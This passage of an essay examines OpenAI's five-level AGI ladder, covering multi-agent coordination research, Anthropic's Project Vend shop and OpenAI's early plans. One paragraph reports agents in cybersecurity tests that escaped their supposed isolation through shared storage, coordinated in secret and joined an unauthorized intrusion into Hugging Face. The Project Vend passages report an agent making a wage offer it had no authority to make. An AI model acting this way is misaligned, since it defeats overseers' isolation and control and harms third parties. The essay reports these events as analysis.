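The same announcement included a result in physics, but it too was a proof. It established that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as rigorous mathematics. A proof of this kind can't show whether a theory describes the real world. That requires measurements, so a system that can only think is at a disadvantage.

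Biology depends on such evidence at almost every stage. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it said that keeping a complicated argument coherent and connecting distant ideas would also be useful in fields such as biology and medicine. Those abilities could help a biologist decide what to test, but they can't supply the test's result. Suppose a biologist wants to know what a newly found enzyme does. A reasoner without tools could list possibilities from what it learned in training, and an agent could shorten the list by searching databases for similar enzymes. But databases hold only what people have already measured, so settling the question would generally take laboratory work.

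Engineering often falls between mathematics and biology. A program can estimate the lift of a wing quickly, so an AI can try many shapes. But the estimate is only as accurate as the program's model of the air, and an aircraft builder would still want to test the wing in a wind tunnel.

The time each test takes also limits how many wrong ideas a system can try. If each test of the battery takes a month, testing 100 ideas one after another takes more than eight years, while a computer might get through 100 calculations in an afternoon. Slow tests make good reasoning more valuable, since a system that picks the right idea early saves years of work. They also make it more useful to have many agents running tests at the same time, if there is enough equipment.

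The time and expense of checking ideas therefore partly support OpenAI's order. If scientists in a field already have more good ideas than they can test, a better reasoner will mostly add more untested ideas, and an agent that can run tests is more useful. But many of those tests need a laboratory, and an agent that works on a computer can't pipette a sample or make cells grow faster. In such fields, the arrival of innovators may depend more on machines that agents can control than on better agents, but none of the five levels mentions robots or equipment.

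### One result or a research programme

Putting innovators after agents makes much more sense if innovation means a sustained research programme rather than a single new result. A reasoner can produce a single result by itself if the problem is well defined and the answer is easy to check. To run a programme, a system has to keep going after failures, use what each attempt reveals and choose the next question, often for years. The order fits partly because of how Altman worded the levels, but the two kinds of work also differ in practice.

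Daniel Litt, a co-author of the companion paper, pointed out that many mathematicians in his field work on programmes rather than problems. He thought well-known open questions there usually need new theory, not just a clever argument. The best autonomous AI mathematics, by contrast, had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI's October release fits that description. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the original list. A system working through a list can skip whatever it can't solve, but this is often impossible in a research programme because later steps depend on particular earlier ones.

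An AI working from a list also doesn't have to find the questions itself. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) discussed First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, and relayed the test's creators' view that most research isn't about well-specified problems. Researchers have to work out what the question is. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it said that people choose the problems that matter, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next. OpenAI's automated "research intern" also works under human direction.

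Some of the October results do build on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a single procedure can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page solution depends on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers in the release cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Research programmes grow this way, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for most of them outsiders can't tell whether the model or its operators decided to connect the results.

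Making sense of the results has also fallen largely to people. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things, but he added that people could leave the understanding to AI if they were happy to. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts for the company's three discoveries later that month "raw research data", and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

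A closer partnership produced the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician, Alpöge, found the proof while working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians then checked by computer. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. By his account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude clearly aided in the discovery, so it meets the chart's wording for Level 4. But Alpöge chose the question and directed the search, which in Altman's version would be the innovator's job.

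## Why do organizations come last?

OpenAI has said very little about Level 5 and has given no reason for putting it last. The chart defines it in one line. Altman told Y Combinator that an organization would do an innovator's work at the scale of a company, but called the level "slightly amorphous". *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* describes the levels as five things people do "in increasing order of difficulty", ending with organizing together. Human history doesn't obviously support that order, since people ran armies and trading companies long before anyone earned a living as a scientist.

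If the order is about prerequisites instead, it implies that organizations need both agents and innovators. The need for agents is plausible, but the need for innovators is the weakest step on the ladder, unless OpenAI had a particular kind of organization in mind.

### What an organization adds

OpenAI hasn't listed the abilities that Level 5 requires, but the work of running an ordinary business, such as a haulage firm with 40 lorries, suggests what they are. A single agent could plan one delivery, but running the firm takes many agents at once. They will probably do better if they divide up jobs such as planning routes, sending invoices and answering customers. When a lorry breaks down, every agent whose work depends on it has to find out, or the firm will promise a delivery it can't make. The agents therefore need shared records. Some also have to delegate jobs to others and check the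 results. The system as a whole has to pursue the firm's goals, such as making a profit this year, for months after any one delivery is over.

Level 3 already includes some features of an organization, because Altman's description of agents included "working together". His interviewer, Garry Tan, remarked that several self-correcting agents working together sounded like an organization at a very small scale. If a group that small qualifies as Level 5, then Level 5 could arrive almost as soon as Level 3. The chart doesn't rule this out, because it sets no minimum size for an organization, which could be anything from a corner shop to OpenAI.

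Level 5 also differs from AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. An AI that ran one haulage firm as well as its present managers would meet the chart's wording for Level 5 but fall far short of the charter's definition. Conversely, an AI might outperform people at most jobs individually and still be unable to combine them into a working company. Management is valuable work too, but an AI could be bad at it and still meet the charter's definition, which requires only "most" such work.

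Manheim likened Level 5 to Nick Bostrom's collective superintelligence, an idea that *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) also connects to firms. But Bostrom's term requires a group to far outperform any existing mind or group across many general fields. Today's companies don't meet that standard, and an AI that only did a company's work wouldn't either. Manheim's comparison therefore holds only if AI organizations turn out to be much better than human ones.

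### Do organizations need agents?

An organization has to act, and even a consultancy that sells only advice must find clients, meet deadlines and send bills. It does this for months, and small errors compound over long tasks, so an organization seems to need everything a Level 3 agent needs and more.

The individual agents in an AI organization may not need to run for days. A hospital ward runs for years on nurses who work 12-hour shifts, because each nurse leaves notes for the next. An AI organization could use agents that each work for an hour, as long as they kept good enough records. The organization as a whole would still act for days on its owner's behalf, so it would be an agent by OpenAI's definition even if none of its parts were. It is therefore almost true by definition that every organization is an agent, but this doesn't mean developers must build long-running agents first and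 then organize them.

However, a single agent can see its whole history, whereas agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages when they hand over work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) calls this a "coordination tax". Whether short-lived agents can replace a long-running one depends on how large this tax is.

### When several agents beat one

In some recent work, adding agents to a team made its token use more efficient only while the team was small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests in which teams of agents built web applications. Up to about eight agents, each addition reduced the number of tokens used per agent. Beyond that, both the total and the amount per agent rose. Token counts don't measure quality or speed, so a larger team might still be worthwhile if it built a better application or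 finished sooner.

Imas and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such a limit. They distinguish competence, which is how well workers do their own tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work with others. Dividing up the work raises output per worker quickly at first and then levels off, while the burden of keeping up with colleagues goes on growing. In their main example, the number of workers that gives the highest output per worker is

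best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures coordination. AI that coordinates as well as the average person in the example, with *c* at 0.78, does best in firms of about seven copies. If *c* rises to 0.95, the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so making each agent better at its own job raises output without making larger firms more efficient.

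The similarity between the model's seven copies and the web tests' eight agents is a coincidence, because the economists chose their numbers for illustration. They also stress that the model's scenarios aren't forecasts. Still, the model gives a reason to treat organizations as a separate level. If coordination is a distinct ability, better reasoners and agents won't automatically become good organizations.

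The same example shows why division of labour matters. A team of six coders who are poor writers produces 5.0 units per person. A team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 per person, because each member's strength covers another's weakness. Copies of one AI model don't get this benefit, since they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. But copies may coordinate better than people. Imas and colleagues point out that copies can share an entire working state, such as all the code and calculations so far, and have no careers of their own to pursue.

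In a controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues compared a single AI agent with four kinds of AI team on six sets of practical tasks. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so a team couldn't outperform the single agent just by doing more work.

| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
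|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing, with agents messaging one another directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game, with any kind of team | 39% to 70% worse |

Agents can work on different parts of a company's financial analysis at the same time. In the planning game, each step limits what can come next, so splitting the work mostly leaves each agent with only part of the information. Checking also made a large difference. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

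In the experiment, adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. As models improve, more tasks will pass that threshold, and teams may become less useful for those tasks. This doesn't make organizations unnecessary, because the experiment divided a fixed budget among the agents, while a real firm hires more people because it has more work than one person can do. A haulage firm with 40 lorries would need many agents even if each could plan a route perfectly.

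Much larger teams have since appeared, including the about 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Their size shows that AI can apply a lot of labour to one goal, but not how well the agents coordinated. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from what a single agent can do over a long time. They also report that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to train agents to divide up work, because the agents tended to settle into working separately.

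Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents communicated and acted together, as an organization needs to, but they lacked effective checking and responsibility for the goal that people had given them.

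### Trials in real workplaces

The newest workplace evidence comes from AI that joins human organizations. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers gave more than 20 teams an AI teammate for five months. The agent had its own account and could act without being asked. It did a lot of useful work, but it often took minor problems to senior people. When someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it shared the unfinished draft before the poster's owner was ready to show it.

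Both mistakes happened because the agent didn't understand who should know what, or who should decide, not because it failed at the task itself. An organization depends on both kinds of understanding. Mollick, who studies AI at work, argues more generally that AI is still "single-player". Executives tell him that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with it, but that their companies struggle to fit these teams into everyone else's work. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit the distinction between competence and coordination.

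Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) described Claude agents that bought and sold goods for the company's staff. There were many agents, but they traded for different people, so they formed a market rather than an organization. They didn't have to share a goal or take responsibility for one another's work.

Anthropic's earlier shop experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), came closer to Level 5. It began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 running a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, reported in December 2025, newer models ran the business with better tools for research and record-keeping. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

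The shopkeeper, called Claudius, also got two AI colleagues. One was a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the business had started making money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots.

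The other colleague, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a profit. Anthropic thought Clothius worked better than Cash partly because its role was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a related distinction between adding agents that work in parallel and giving agents different roles. In the shop, adding a specialist helped more than adding a manager, although two agents in one business are weak evidence.

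Some of the biggest improvements came from making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. But the shop still needed people for more than stacking shelves. Claudius offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to make the offer. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Anthropic has released much stronger models since then, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what AI can do now, but they show some of what running even a tiny business requires.

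Simulated companies offer a more standardized test. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark first released in 2024, places an agent in an imitation software firm, where it writes code, uses internal websites and messages simulated colleagues. Its developers found that the best agent completed 30 percent of the tasks without help, a result that Kim and colleagues cite. The agents tested used an earlier generation of models. Even a perfect score wouldn't amount to Level 5, because each task is a job for one employee and none requires the agent to decide what the company should do.

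### A company with no people

Altman has talked about AI companies mostly in terms of how few people they would need. When Tan asked in 2024 whether companies earning billions of dollars a year might have fewer than 100 employees, or even just one, Altman said this seemed to be happening. In *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more* (2025), the podcast host Rowan Cheung asked when agents would run a billion-dollar company. Altman said people were now speculating about the first company with no people. He expected it to take years rather than months.

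Cheung also asked what was holding back agents that could work for a week without feedback. Altman named smarter models, longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and better memory. An organization would need all three, but none of them is the ability to invent. In the same interview he said that AI was already making very small discoveries, an early sign of Level 4, while he expected a company without people to be years away. That order fits the ladder as a forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that the company would need an innovator.

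Altman also called new discoveries the AGI-like achievement he cared about most. If the ladder ranked achievements by their importance to him, innovators might come after organizations.

In *The future of the firm*, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski describe a more gradual change. They consider how AI might join a company beneath its human staff, beside them or between its layers of management. OpenAI published the essay on its website in October 2026, but the two say in a note that the views aren't the company's. According to *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, the essay is about hybrid firms rather than full automation and contains no new data.

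In the scenario where AI works beneath people, each employee starts by supervising one or two agents. These agents gradually learn to coordinate, until each employee acts as the board of what amounts to a small company, with its own AI managers, accountants and lawyers. If this happened, AI organizations could exist inside ordinary companies long before any company ran without people. Asirvatham and Mokski also argue that AI with a broader range is harder to build but easier for a firm to adopt, because an executive can hand it a whole function instead of waiting for staff to learn a new tool. So Level 5 might spread quickly once it exists, even if it is the hardest level to build.

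Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a note quoted by TechRadar that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." This is compatible with Level 5, which concerns what AI can do. A company could keep people in charge even if AI could run it without them.

### Do organizations need innovators?

Most organizations get by without the kind of discovery that Altman described at Level 4. As Manheim pointed out, people run grocery stores and taxi firms without being scientists. A grocer has to keep the shelves full, set prices and respond when a competitor opens nearby. That takes judgment, but the grocer can usually copy what has worked elsewhere, such as using barcodes.

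Almost every organization needs some innovation if the term includes small changes, such as a new way to arrange the shop. A firm that never does anything new, one could argue, will eventually fail. But by that definition many reasoners and agents would also count as innovators, and Level 4 would hardly be a separate stage.

The evidence from Project Vend also counts against the dependency. Claudius struggled because it trusted customers too readily and didn't know the limits of its authority, not because it lacked inventions. Checklists and better records helped it improve. In Imas and colleagues' model, AI with only modest skills can end up running one giant firm in a large enough market, as long as it coordinates well. The model assumes the very good coordination that this outcome mainly depends on, but it shows how an organization could be powerful without being an innovator.

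Organizing agents could be a way to reach the higher abilities rather than the last stage after them. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. The Navier–Stokes result is only a partial example of this, because people directed some of the agents' work.

The best defence of OpenAI's order is that its leaders meant a research organization. At DevDay in October 2024, where he also listed the five levels, Altman said that AI that was materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel like "some sort of important discontinuity" and would be "a good milestone". A research laboratory has to make discoveries, so the order makes sense if Level 4 is one scientist and Level 5 is a whole laboratory of them. This reading also fits Altman's description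 of Level 5 as an innovator's work at the scale of a company.

This reading is plausible, but Altman didn't connect the milestone to Level 5, and he immediately added that it was probably still right to think of progress as a smooth curve. The reading also makes the level much narrower than the name "Organizations" suggests. It would exclude nearly every business in the world and cover only part of OpenAI, which also has to sell products and deal with regulators. The commentator also pointed out that this reading puts something OpenAI had said it wouldn't build at the top of its ladder, because its safety rules at the time treated fully autonomous AI research as a critical risk and the company had promised not to train models that posed one.

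Even a research organization might not need innovators first. A group of agents could together make discoveries that none could make alone, and Levels 4 and 5 would then arrive at the same time. OpenAI's order would fit exactly only if each member of the organization had to be able to do original research.

OpenAI's laboratory is moving in this direction. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, based on an eight-hour day, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the working time, but not necessarily three-quarters of the research. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people, which would leave them the part of the work that makes an organization responsible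 for a goal.

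## Which earlier OpenAI plans had a similar order?

None of OpenAI's earlier plans sets out the ladder's sequence of conversation, reasoning and action. As Altman remembers it, the founders' 2015 plan resembles the two lowest levels, but his co-founder Greg Brockman remembers their order reversed. The goals OpenAI published in 2016 were mostly about agents, and the company spent its first years teaching programs to play games and a robot hand to handle objects. The closest match is a short forecast in an essay Altman wrote in 2021.

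### Two memories of the founding plan

In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman recalled writing down a three-step technical plan in November 2015, before OpenAI existed: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, and gradually learn more complicated things. Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, and pretraining a language model is one form of it.

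Brockman returned to the subject in an April 2026 podcast interview, The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder*, which credits the Napa meeting with "the three-step technical plan OpenAI has followed for a decade". Summify's automated summary of the interview, *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, lists the steps in the same order as in 2020.

Altman remembers a different list. He told Y Combinator in 2024 that the goals from an early offsite were "figure out how to do unsupervised learning, solve RL" (reinforcement learning), and never have more than 120 people. He said OpenAI missed the third goal, but the first two had pointed in the right direction. He was not certain of the details, adding "I think this is right", and had at first said the list was on a flip chart in Brockman's apartment.

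The difference matters because the two methods correspond roughly to the ladder's two lowest levels. Unsupervised learning produces the language model behind a chatbot, and reinforcement learning turned such models into reasoners, so Altman's order matches the ladder and Brockman's reverses it. Brockman's version is probably more reliable because he gave it four years before OpenAI had a reasoner. Altman gave his two months after the release of o1, when he could easily have remembered the plan in the order that had just worked.

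Brockman and Altman could also both be right, because Brockman's list roughly fits the order in which OpenAI developed the methods and Altman's fits the order in which it combined them. OpenAI made reinforcement learning work on a large scale in a video game, then made pretraining work on text. Years later it combined the two in o1, applying reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Both versions of the plan list methods and have no stages for agents, scientific discovery or organizations, unless "more complicated things" covers them. By December 2020, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI had advanced on the first two steps and was focusing on the third. ChatGPT came out two years later, so all five levels of the ladder would fit inside the last step of Brockman's plan. That step is too broad to use for predicting whether agents would come before innovators.

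It didn't include a first step for the founders, either. Altman recalled that about ten people gathered in Brockman's apartment in January 2016, pleased to have started the company, and then asked what they should do now.

### The goals of 2016

In June 2016, OpenAI published technical goals under the names of Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016). The first was to measure progress by how well an agent could achieve its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.

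The other three goals were projects to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words, and train a single agent to solve many different games. OpenAI warned that current ideas would not be enough to reach its long-term goal.

By this measure, progress meant better agents. The document mentions conversation only as an unsolved problem, alongside fully understanding a document and following complex instructions. OpenAI thought there were promising algorithms for translation and question answering, but none for these "more advanced linguistic goals". Eight years later, OpenAI made conversation the first of the ladder's five levels.

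In its 2016 language project, OpenAI described something like a Level 3 agent, but didn't make a chatbot or a reasoner an earlier stage. The project's agent was supposed to ask for clarification if a task was ambiguous, and Altman's 2024 description of Level 3 also has agents asking people for help.

The numbering of the goals doesn't imply a sequence. OpenAI assigned teams to the projects and expected progress on any of them to help the others, because the projects had "shared cores". The goals were several approaches to one problem, whereas the ladder presents successive stages.

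### Learning to act from scratch

OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing reinforcement learning programs, in April 2016. In December it released the far more ambitious *Universe*, which let an AI agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traced this idea to November 2015, the same month as his three-step plan. The founders imagined that an AI trained only on pixels, keys and mouse movements could eventually do any task people wanted help with.

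Universe launched with about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games. It also had 80 small web tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a recorded copy of a booking site. OpenAI hoped that later agents would manage people's email and calendars.

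Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply their experience to a new problem. The agents of the time couldn't do this. OpenAI said researchers normally started each agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until it learned which actions earned rewards. One such agent learned the video game Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same very fast version scored −11. But learning Pong didn't help an agent with a task like booking a flight. On some of the web tasks, rewards were so hard to find that agents needed to copy recordings of people instead.

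Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers on the web tasks, now thinks the project came much too soon. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field's enthusiasm for games, which OpenAI shared, had been "a misstep". He had been suspicious of games and wanted an agent that could do office work, but his own approach failed because an agent that presses keys at random earns rewards too rarely to learn from them. "You have to get the language model first," he said, because pretraining gives a neural network the internal representations it needs.

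Karpathy left OpenAI before the interview and wasn't discussing the ladder, but he gave a clearer reason for putting language below action than OpenAI ever has. The same argument explains why reasoners start from pretrained models. It doesn't explain why reasoners should come between language models and agents, because Karpathy went straight from one to the other.

OpenAI's agents did much better when they could practise in a simulation for long enough. In 2017 its program for Dota 2, an online battle game, beat professional players one-on-one, and in 2019 a team of five copies beat the world champions. A robot hand trained in simulation learned to turn a block to a requested position and later to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. None of these systems could hold a conversation. If OpenAI had based a ladder on its own achievements in 2017, it would probably have put acting near the bottom.

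### How language models took over

The change of direction began with *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), for which OpenAI researchers trained a model only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The model also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and a single unit in the network held almost all of this information. A simple classifier built on the model's representations scored 91.8 percent on a standard sentiment test, where the previous best was 90.2 percent. It matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

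How the model had improved the score mattered more than the small improvement itself. Nobody had rewarded the model for judging sentiment or told it which reviews were favourable. It picked up the ability while learning only to predict text, and researchers could then use that ability for a new task. Universe was supposed to produce this kind of transfer between tasks, but the text-prediction model did so first.

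Altman gives most of the credit to the researcher Alec Radford, who he thinks did the work alone, although the paper also lists two co-authors. He said it took people a while to understand how important the result was. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he said OpenAI turned to language while it was busy with a video game and a robot hand. "One person, and then eventually a team" became excited about unsupervised learning and language models, which led to GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

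OpenAI didn't abandon its agents at once. In *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, a conference talk that September, Brockman (2018) presented robotic manipulation, Dota 2 and language understanding side by side. He attributed all three to simple ideas and large amounts of computing, and said that the computing in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. The talk's published summary did not suggest that language came first. By 2020 the balance had shifted, and Brockman told Tech Brew that GPT-3 was OpenAI's first general-purpose system with immediate commercial value.

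Even then, the company doesn't seem to have planned for chatbots to come first. Its first product was a service that let developers use GPT-3 in their own software, and its first consumer product, Altman told Sequoia Capital, was the image generator DALL-E. Before ChatGPT came out, he said in Greylock's *AI for the Next Era* that earlier chatbots had been too early. He thought a "human level chatbot interface" could now work and might give people medical advice or lessons, but he described it as a business opportunity rather than a step towards AGI.

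Brockman's account of the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT, the product that now defines Level 1, also makes it unlikely that OpenAI was following a plan. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and released ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5 mainly to get its systems ready for the newer model. He expected GPT-4 to change the world but was surprised that people loved GPT-3.5.

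### Whether the agents were a detour

Altman told Y Combinator that he "had no idea that language models were going to be the thing", though Radford might have. He said that much of OpenAI's early work had built up scientific understanding but was "not on the short path", and that with today's knowledge the company could have covered the same ground far faster. If robots and game-playing agents were off the short path, it presumably began with language models, as the ladder does.

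But the early agents contributed to the chatbots that followed. Brockman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the Dota 2 project, which started with just 16 processor cores, first showed OpenAI clearly that AI improves with scale. He said OpenAI had never set out to prove this. When he discussed the Dota player in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, he cited the Amazon review model as an example of the new behaviour that larger models might show.

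Altman's history of OpenAI, *Ten years* (2025), also gives agents an important place. It names three foundational results from 2017: the Dota matches, the sentiment neuron and a method of reinforcement learning from human preferences. Researchers first demonstrated that method on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later used it to make pretrained models helpful in conversation, so OpenAI learned part of how to build a chatbot by building agents.

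This history shows that a laboratory can learn its methods in a different order from the one in which useful abilities appear. Acting is still not a prerequisite for conversation, since researchers could have developed the preference method on text from the start and discovered the benefits of scale in language models.

OpenAI has since returned to the idea behind Universe. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that in 2026 the company gave up video generation to concentrate on its language models, and that it is focusing on AI that uses a person's computer for them. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold" with Astra, the model OpenAI was then launching. OpenAI took more than ten years to build the agent its founders imagined in 2015, and did so by developing language models first.

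### "Moore's Law for Everything"

Altman published his essay "Moore's Law for Everything" in March 2021, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. Most of it argues that AI will make labour much cheaper and that governments should tax companies and land to share the wealth. One short passage forecasts what "computer programs that can think" will do, and when, though the essay isn't a research plan.

| Forecast in the essay | When | Nearest levels on the ladder |
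|---|---|---|
| Read legal documents and give medical advice | Within five years, so by 2026 | 1 and 2 |
| Do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions | Within ten years, so by 2031 | 3 for the work, 1 for companionship |
| Do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries | In the decades after that | 4, and perhaps 5 |

In both sequences, programs broadly start by reading and advising, then do work in the world, and eventually make discoveries. Both also start with what a language model can do through text alone, whereas OpenAI's 2016 goals did not.

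The first forecast doesn't separate chatbots from reasoners, and events suggest that the distinction was unnecessary. Garry Tan, who interviewed Altman at Y Combinator, said the legal start-up Casetext had found that GPT-3.5 made things up too often. With GPT-4, Casetext's founder could get the results he wanted by breaking the work into small enough pieces, and he later sold the company for $650 million. GPT-4 came out in 2023, well before o1, so AI was doing useful legal work while OpenAI still placed itself on Level 1.

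The second forecast fits the ladder worst. Assembly-line work involves action, but it requires a body, and an agent could reach Level 3 without one. Companionship doesn't fit well with factory work, since a chatbot can provide a form of it through conversation.

The essay also predicted new scientific discoveries too late, placing them in the decades after the first ten years, which means the 2030s at the earliest. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, little more than five years after the essay appeared. Mathematics was an easier place to start than a laboratory science, but Altman hadn't distinguished between them. The ladder avoids this mistake, partly because it has no dates and partly because it doesn't place discovery after physical work.

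### How much of the ladder was a forecast?

Putting reasoners after chatbots required little foresight, because when OpenAI's staff saw the ladder in July 2024, ChatGPT had been available for more than a year and a half and o1 was two months from release.

The two lowest levels don't fully match the company's history either, because they leave out the years it spent on agents before it had a chatbot. If OpenAI excludes those agents as too narrow, the ladder covers only the work that led to its most general systems. Nobody at OpenAI has said that its leaders chose the order by looking back at that work, but this explanation fits the order better than any plan the company wrote beforehand does.

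Levels 3 and above were predictions, though OpenAI had some control over whether they came true. It had wanted general-purpose agents since 2015 and intended to build them next, so placing them third partly reflected its own priorities. Innovators also have a precedent, because the 2021 essay had already put discovery after more routine work. Organizations appear in none of these earlier plans, unless they count as "more complicated things" or "almost everything", so OpenAI's history offered very little guidance on whether they belonged above innovators.

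## Which other roadmaps shared or reversed the order?

Other researchers have described routes to highly capable AI, some decades before OpenAI showed its staff the ladder. The roadmaps differ in what they rank and in whether the lower steps are prerequisites for the higher ones. Those that build up to scientific discovery tend to put it near the end, as OpenAI does. The beginnings vary much more, because several researchers started with action and expected reasoning to follow. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of these roadmaps influenced its leaders, and a similar order isn't evidence that one did.

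### From chatbot to automated researcher

The closest match to the ladder is Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, about five weeks before OpenAI's staff meeting. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until that spring, forecast that chatbots would become agents resembling remote coworkers, and that by about 2027 such agents could do the work of an AI researcher.

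Unlike OpenAI, he explained why one stage would lead to the next. He thought the models behind chatbots could do much more than users saw. Even a brilliant new employee would achieve little if they had to answer every question instantly, knew nothing about the company and had no computer. He thought developers could turn a chatbot into a coworker by removing the same handicaps.

Aschenbrenner converted tokens into human working time, at about 100 tokens a minute, to show what longer thinking might add. A chatbot that could use only a few hundred tokens well was doing a few minutes' thinking. A million tokens would equal about 167 hours, or four working weeks. OpenAI later trained o1 to think for longer, so his path has something like a reasoner between the chatbot and the agent. But he treated longer thinking as one of several improvements an agent needs, not as a separate stage.

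The step from coworker to researcher follows almost by definition. AI research mostly happens on computers, so an agent that can do any job on a computer can do AI research. Aschenbrenner expected a huge number of copies to do this research at once and make a decade of progress in a year or less. Together they would resemble a research laboratory, which is the most favourable reading of OpenAI's Level 5.

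OpenAI's progress has broadly followed this sequence, from o1 in 2024 to the automated "research intern" it announced in September 2026. But Aschenbrenner was describing only the kind of invention that comes from sustained work on improving AI. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture made its discovery without working like a coworker. His order is therefore more convincing for a laboratory's daily work than for a single original idea.

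Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI, so he and its leaders may have drawn on the same conversations. No public evidence shows that they did, or that his essays shaped the ladder.

### Machines that design better machines

The idea that AI would eventually take over research is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever (reproduced in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

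In Good's version, superior intellect comes before the invention of better machines only because of how he defines ultraintelligence. A machine that couldn't design better machines than human engineers can wouldn't count as ultraintelligent, however well it did everything else. His argument therefore can't show which abilities an inventor needs.

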